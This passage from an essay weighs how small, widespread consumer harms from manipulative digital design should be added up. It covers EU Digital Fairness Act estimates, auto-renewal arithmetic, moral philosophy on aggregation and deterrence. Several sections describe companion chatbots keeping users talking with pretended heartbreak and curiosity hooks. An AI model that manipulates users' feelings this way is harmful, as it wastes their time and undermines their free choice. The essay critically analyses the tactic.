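The loss is the difference in value between what someone did and the best thing they would otherwise have done. If an evening hour is worth 10 euros to a woman and she gets 7 euros' worth of pleasure from a chatbot that kept her talking for that hour, she has lost 3 euros. Counting the whole hour as a loss, as the opening example did, gives an upper limit.

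One way to measure how much people enjoy a service is to ask how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram, if other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

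Answers to one question imply that TikTok would be worth $59 million over four weeks to a million such students, while answers to the other imply that it would cost them $28 million. Many evidently used the app because everyone else did. The resulting loss is real, but it can arise without manipulative design, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to autoplay or infinite scroll.

The disputed design itself can also produce benefits. In a comment on the Digital Fairness Act published by Mondaq, economists who have worked on similar cases urged the Commission to consider the overall effect on consumers. One of their examples was subscription cancellation, where a page offering departing customers a discount wastes a few seconds for most of them but saves money for those who are happy to stay at the lower price.

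### From 30% to 3%

Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers whose contracts renew automatically every year. Some would have left if asked first, and each of them pays 40 euros for something they no longer want. The others save about a minute a month by not having to renew manually, which is worth 2 euros a year at 10 euros an hour.

| | 30% affected | 3% affected |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers who would have left | 3 million | 300,000 |
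| Their loss, at 40 euros each | 120 million euros | 12 million euros |
| Gain to the other subscribers, at 2 euros each | 14 million euros | 19.4 million euros |
| Net result | Loss of 106 million euros | Gain of 7.4 million euros |

Reducing the affected share from 30% to 3% cuts the gross loss by 90% and turns a large net loss into a small net gain. The break-even point is just under 5%. An official who had only the laboratory result and one who had only the government trials could reach opposite conclusions about the same contract.

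The result also depends on which alternative is compared with automatic renewal. The calculation uses renewal by hand, but the company could instead keep automatic renewal and send a yearly reminder. If each of the 10 million subscribers spent five seconds on the reminder, their time would be worth about 140,000 euros in total. If the reminder prompted even a tenth of the 300,000 unwilling subscribers to cancel, they would save 1.2 million euros. In the Apple case, Ohlhausen weighed only the benefits of the disputed practice. Under that approach, omitting the reminder would do more harm than good even if only 3% of subscribers were unwilling to renew.

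### The Commission's billions

The European Commission has published two estimates with its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act. According to TechCentral.ie, the Commission estimates that unfair practices cost EU consumers 10.3 billion euros a year and says that more than 80% of popular e-commerce websites and apps contain manipulative marketing tactics. Cyprus Mail reports that the new measures could save consumers up to 13.7 billion euros a year.

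The 80% figure measures exposure to the tactics, not how many shoppers bought something because of them. The cookie banner study suggests that some tactics probably changed very few decisions.

The savings are larger than the losses, but a law can't prevent more harm than there is, so the two figures must cover different things. One difference may be scope, because The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* makes clear that the 13.7 billion euros is for all the measures together, including the Commission's new enforcement powers.

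The 10.3 billion and 13.7 billion euro estimates may also differ in whether they count lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi describes the 13.7 billion euros as including the value of lost time. An earlier Commission estimate, of at least 7.9 billion euros a year, excluded both time and non-financial harm such as harm to mental health, according to the European Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*. If the 10.3 billion euros also covers only money, lost time could explain the gap.

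The gap is 3.4 billion euros. At 10 euros an hour, that is 340 million hours, or about 45 minutes a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. This is believable, but it is far less than the time Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's results would imply if they applied to Europeans. If the Commission did count time, it probably did not count most unwanted scrolling. It also seems certain that the new rules would not prevent every financial loss, in which case the time would have to be worth more than 3.4 billion euros.

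Press accounts differ on this, however. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* attributes the savings to people no longer paying unnecessarily high prices or paying for subscriptions they do not want, both of which are monetary losses.

The estimated savings may also be too high for the law as the Commission drafted it. The impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the draft's article on personalised advertising contains no such ban. If the estimate assumed one, the proposal would save less. The Commission's figure of "up to" 13.7 billion euros is also a maximum, whereas its earlier figure of 7.9 billion was a minimum.

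That earlier figure came from the 2024 "fitness check", a review of whether existing consumer law still worked. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission publishes long-awaited Digital Fitness Check* (2024) compares it with the cost to businesses of complying with EU consumer law, which was at most 737 million euros a year. The harm is nearly eleven times the cost, but consumers suffered these losses while the law was already in force, so the ratio doesn't show whether regulation is worth its cost. To judge that, we would need to know how much larger the losses would be without the existing law or, for a new law, how much it would reduce them.

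Inflation, better data or counting a wider range of practices could explain some or all of the increase from 7.9 to 10.3 billion euros, so the increase does not prove that companies behaved worse after 2024.

### What an average can hide

Divided among all EU residents, 10.3 billion euros is about 23 euros each, which few people would notice over a year. But if a tenth of the population bore the whole loss, it would be about 230 euros each, and if one person in a thousand did, about 23,000 euros. The last case is far-fetched for hidden fees, but not for fraud. The total alone does not show how the loss is distributed.

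The companion experiments were too small to detect rare dependence, but even large experiments can miss severe harm to a few people if researchers report only averages. Suppose a feed makes 1% of its users much more depressed, by one standard deviation, and has no effect on anyone else. Average depression then rises by 0.01 standard deviations. Even with 10,000 people in each group, chance often produces a difference of that size, so the researchers would probably report no effect. On a platform with 45 million users, the feed would make 450,000 people much more depressed.

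Researchers can look for such groups by analysing different kinds of user separately. When Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues did this, women under 25 seemed to account for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram, and people over 35 for most of the benefit of leaving Facebook. They rightly described this analysis as exploratory, because anyone who compares enough groups will find some differences by chance.

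It would also help to publish how many people lost more than a certain amount, alongside the total. When the loss is time, a company could compare the heaviest 1% of users who had a feature with the heaviest 1% of those who did not. Looking only at heavy users who had the feature would not be enough, since some of them would have used the app just as much without it.

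## Arguments for and against adding small harms together

A regulator who knows that a tactic takes 87 million hours a year from users still has to decide whether that total matters when nobody loses more than a few hours. Moral philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly using invented cases that are much more disturbing than a chatbot's goodnight message.

### The Harmless Torturers

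The best-known argument for taking tiny harms seriously comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel any single turn, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

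Parfit calls these people the Harmless Torturers and thinks each of them acts just as wrongly as before. In his view, an act can be wrong because of its effects even if nobody could notice them.

He defends this with an example about helping people. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for a thousand very thirsty men, who will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice. But amounts this small must be able to relieve thirst. Otherwise, a man who drank a whole pint would be just as thirsty as one who drank a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

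There are two ways to explain what each Harmless Torturer does wrong. The wrong may be causing a large total amount of suffering, spread over a thousand people, or belonging to a group that together puts every victim in severe pain. Only the first explanation supports adding up harms to separate people.

In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) tests that explanation by changing who the victims are. He imagines a thousand "Inflictors" who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people, with no two Inflictors sharing a victim. A million people feel one slight pain each, and nobody is in agony. If the Harmless Torturers' shocks are just as slight, each Inflictor causes as much total suffering as each Harmless Torturer. McMahan still considers the Inflictors' conduct much less wrong, and doubts that it would be as bad even if each had five thousand victims. The Harmless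 Torturers' conduct is worse because they add to a severe harm that particular people suffer.

A tactic that takes 5 minutes a week from each of 20 million users is much more like the Inflictors' shocks than like Parfit's example, because the lost minutes belong to different people. Parfit's example therefore doesn't show that a diffuse harm is as bad as the same total harm concentrated in fewer people. But McMahan thinks the Inflictors act wrongly, so on his view a harm that is slight for each person can still be a reason to stop whoever causes it.

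Parfit's example fits better when small harms from many sources fall on the same person. An essay in The New York Times applies it to online shaming, where each participant may only like or share a post, but millions can take part. It also fits someone who uses a dozen apps, each from a different company, that each keep her for 5 extra minutes a week. Each company takes about 4 hours a year from her, and together they take 52. An authority that examines one company at a time would find only a trivial loss in each case.

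A company that dropped its tactic would give this user back only 5 of the 60 minutes she loses each week, and might lose business to its competitors. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, discusses a similar problem with pollution. Scanlon argues that when people need a shared rule and don't yet have one, they should help establish it as well as behave well in private. That is a good argument for a common rule on engagement tactics, but it relies on harms adding up within one person's life, not across different people.

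### One man's agony and a football match

T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, also made the best-known argument against adding small harms together. In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, he imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is receiving extremely painful shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. This would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching and that has an hour left. Jones's injury won't get worse if he waits until the match ends. Scanlon thinks his colleagues should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

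Scanlon's theory, contractualism, explains why. Under this theory, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. In the original version, we compare people's complaints one at a time. No viewer's complaint about missing fifteen minutes of football comes close to Jones's complaint about his agony, and the viewers may not combine theirs.

Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage and doubts that it reflects commonly held moral convictions. One of his readers suggested that the number of viewers may not be the issue, because Jones is suffering a harm while the viewers would only miss a benefit.

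Comparing complaints one at a time also gives strange results when the harms are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers on one rock or one on another. All six have the same complaint about being left to drown, so the method can't easily explain why the lifeguard should save the five. The result is even harder to accept when the choice is between sparing one person a hundred years of agony and sparing a million people a hundred years minus a day each. The one person has a slightly stronger complaint than any of the million, so the method favors sparing that person.

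Scanlon now thinks he was wrong to rule out adding altogether. In his 2025 paper he accepts that the number of people can matter, but only if their interests are relevant to the decision, and he thinks a stranger's enjoyment of a football match isn't relevant to whether we should leave a man in agony. He admits that he has no general account of which interests are relevant, and that deciding this is itself broadly a moral question.

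### From one death to many headaches

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough trivial harms can outweigh even a death. He addresses the argument to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. He thinks some very large number of severe mutilations would be worse than one death, and a larger number of slightly less serious injuries would be worse still. The comparisons continue through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each step is worse than the one before, the headaches must be worse than the death.

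Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find a faulty step or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, and both are difficult. It would be odd, for instance, to say that one broken ankle is worse than any number of sprained ones.

Norcross also points out that most people already accept a similar trade-off with speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience to a large number of drivers. Yet few people think the government is morally obliged to impose one. Norcross argues that it makes no difference that nobody knows in advance who will die, since killing people with a bomb is no better if we never learn their names.

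A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that most people on the road run a small risk and also save time, whereas Jones gets nothing from the viewers' pleasure. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) partly answers this with an argument from risk. If five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying, about five will probably die, so one certain death seems better than everyone running that risk. But it also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a day-long headache. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches.

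When regulators assess pollution and safety, they often multiply a small risk by the number of people exposed to it. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles allegedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's approach does. This method works best where the small risks add up to identifiable deaths or illnesses, and a million wasted evenings don't add up to harms of that kind.

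### Adding only harms of similar size

Many philosophers want a view that supports both saving the five swimmers and rescuing Jones. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) defends a middle view, partial aggregation, on which the number of people affected matters in some conflicts but not in others. In a common version, smaller harms can add up against a larger one only if each is close enough to it in severity. Many broken legs might then outweigh a death, but headaches could not, however many people had them.

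Norcross's chain is awkward for defenders of this view. They accept each step, because each harm is close enough in size to the next, but they reject the conclusion the steps lead to. They also have to say how close in size the harms must be, and any precise answer will seem arbitrary.

For diffuse digital harms, however, the middle view gives a fairly clear answer. It only stops small harms from outweighing a much larger harm on the other side, so they still count when both sides have only small interests at stake. If a feature takes 5 minutes from some users and saves others 5 minutes, we can add up the minutes lost and the minutes saved.

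A per-person threshold in law works differently, because it excludes a small loss even when nothing of value is on the other side. Partial aggregation therefore supports the aggravation reading of the AI Act much less than it may seem to, since that reading requires at least one person to suffer significant harm.

### When the other side is a company's profit

In most disputes about engagement tactics, sparing many users a small harm would not require anyone to suffer a severe one, as Jones does with his electric shocks. If the companion app had to replace its goodnight hook with a plain "goodnight", the company would earn a little less.

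The app may gain very little from the extra time compared with what users lose. If it made about 16 cents in advertising per hour, as in the earlier example about the price of attention, the 87 million extra hours would bring in about 14 million euros. Even if users enjoyed most of that time and lost only 3 euros' worth of value per hour, they would lose about 260 million euros in total.

The argument for adding small harms together is weaker for lost money than for lost time, because the company gains the money its customers lose. When Orkin raised its fees, its gains and its customers' losses added up to nearly zero. The increases were wrong because Orkin had promised not to make them, and perhaps also because the money mattered more to the customers. Yet the law counts lost money much more readily than lost time.

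A strict one-by-one comparison of losses could even favour the company. If a founder owned half of the companion app, ending the tactic could cost him 7 million euros a year, while no user loses more than about 43 euros, so he would have by far the largest individual complaint. That can't be a good reason to let him continue, because he has no obvious claim to money he makes by manipulating people. But this is a judgement about what he is entitled to, and it doesn't follow from the size of the losses.

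Scanlon's revised view handles this better. In his 2025 paper, he considers a case where the television company needs to turn off its transmitter for routine maintenance. The company must then consider how many people are watching, because it has led them to expect an uninterrupted match and may have charged them for it. Their small interests count here because they have a claim on the company and nobody is in agony. App users who expect honest treatment seem to be in much the same position.

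The transmitter example applies when someone has a grave interest at stake. If a chatbot's persistence sometimes kept a suicidal user talking until help arrived, saving other users a few minutes would be a poor reason to ban the tactic. The example can also count against companies. If the tactic makes one user in a thousand seriously dependent, the company can't justify it by adding up everyone else's mild enjoyment. An authority that accepted that defence would be letting small benefits to millions outweigh severe harm to a few, which is what Scanlon objected to.

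### Would the company be deterred?

The main policy argument for adding small harms together is that a company will otherwise have no reason to stop causing them. If the law applied only to harms of at least 100 euros per person, it would cover a company that took 500 euros from each of 100,000 people, but not one that took 5 euros from each of 10 million, even though both would have made 50 million euros. A company could therefore make the same amount and avoid the law by taking less from each of more people.

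McMahan raises the same problem about torturers. If no Harmless Torturer were liable for more than a trivial harm, ordinary torturers could escape serious liability just by reprogramming their buttons. He takes the point from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who warned that people may organise themselves so that together they cause serious damage but none is fully responsible for it.

This argument is right about incentives, but it concerns what the company gains, and the law can take away that gain without adding up users' losses. It can confiscate the profits, as Germany's unfair competition law allows, or ban the practice and base the penalty on the company's gain. To deter a company that cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught. If that chance is one in five, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain.

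A law with a harm threshold can't penalize a company until the harm crosses that threshold, however large the penalty. If the AI Act doesn't add up the harm across people when applying its threshold, its fine of up to 7% of turnover can't deter a company whose tactic harms each person only slightly. Other laws would then have to deter it, since competition seems to do little against tactics like the curiosity hook.

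### Nearly every design costs someone something

Companies can fairly reply that nearly every design has drawbacks. Suppose a platform with 45 million users moves a button, and each user spends ten seconds looking for it. Together they lose 125,000 hours, worth 1.25 million euros at 10 euros an hour. If the law banned any design that cost users more than a million euros in total, the platform could not move the button.

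A large total of small harms shouldn't be enough to make a design unlawful, and under the laws in question it isn't. The AI Act also requires manipulation or deception, and the FTC also has to show that people couldn't reasonably avoid the injury. These conditions would normally protect an honest redesign, even if the authority added up every second users lost.

The benefits of a design can also be small and widespread. If a new button initially takes ten seconds of each user's time but then saves one second a day, users recover the lost time in ten days. An authority that adds up small harms must add up small benefits too, which makes cases harder to win. It can still insist on counting only the benefits of the disputed feature, not the company's total sales, which Commissioner Wright compared with the harm in the Apple case.

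The objection that companies need predictable limits is harder to answer. A company can't know how a regulator will value an hour of a user's time. American class actions over unwanted texts also show that a modest sum per person can add up to a total judges are unwilling to award.

Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by choosing measures that are easy to count. Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's rules on reporting digital incidents in finance, which use figures such as 10% of a firm's users, 24 hours of disruption, two member states and 100,000 euros in financial impact. A rule on engagement tactics could similarly count users and extra minutes, using figures from the company's own tests, without putting a price on time. The rule would have to require these tests, because companies would otherwise have a good reason not to run them.

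Gomez and colleagues propose that authorities monitor continuing harms with no clear beginning or end against a baseline and step in when their rate or severity changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This would give companies a fairly predictable standard, but it would also treat whatever harm users suffer when monitoring begins as normal. If a tactic already wastes 87 million hours a year, it could keep doing so indefinitely without authorities stepping in.

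### Manipulation without loss

All these arguments are based on the premise that manipulation is wrong because of what people lose. Another view is that manipulation wrongs people regardless of what they lose, in which case the law needs no harm threshold.

Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm, and it occurs even when a user ignores a chatbot's pretended heartbreak. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people relevant evidence and leaves them free to reject it.

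Scanlon's theory can support this conclusion, although he developed it for other cases. He argues that people have reason to want both to avoid particular intrusions and to be confident that others generally accept limits on what they may do, as with privacy. If that applies to manipulation, a user of the companion app can object both to losing 5 minutes and to living with products that are allowed to manipulate her feelings whenever that is profitable. Every other user has the same objection. Each objection is reasonable by itself, so nobody has to add them together, and the company's interest in manipulating her is a weak reply.

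Manipulation is hard to distinguish from persuasion. A good novelist ends a chapter with a cliffhanger, and a friend who says "stay for one more drink" is appealing to affection and perhaps a little to guilt. Even in their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues could not fully separate manipulation from good arguments.

A harm threshold limits the damage when an authority mistakes ordinary persuasion for manipulation, because the persuasion is unlawful only if someone suffered harm or was likely to. Without a threshold, every borderline message could be unlawful, and cautious companies might remove warmth and humour that users like.

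One possible test is whether a technique would still work if users understood it. Pretended heartbreak probably would not work on most people, but a cliffhanger works even on readers who know what the author is doing. The curiosity hook, the most effective tactic in the farewell experiments, falls in between, because users who notice the manipulation are less likely to stay out of curiosity. A test that can't clearly classify this tactic is too uncertain to support heavy fines.

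Legislators can instead ban specific techniques, as Oregon did for chatbots that talk to minors. This gives companies a clear rule, but it doesn't cover techniques the legislators didn't think of.

Even if manipulation is always wrong, much of it is too minor to be worth prosecuting. An agency that can bring only ten cases a year has to choose among hundreds of tactics, and it has good reason to start with those that affect the most people or harm them the most.
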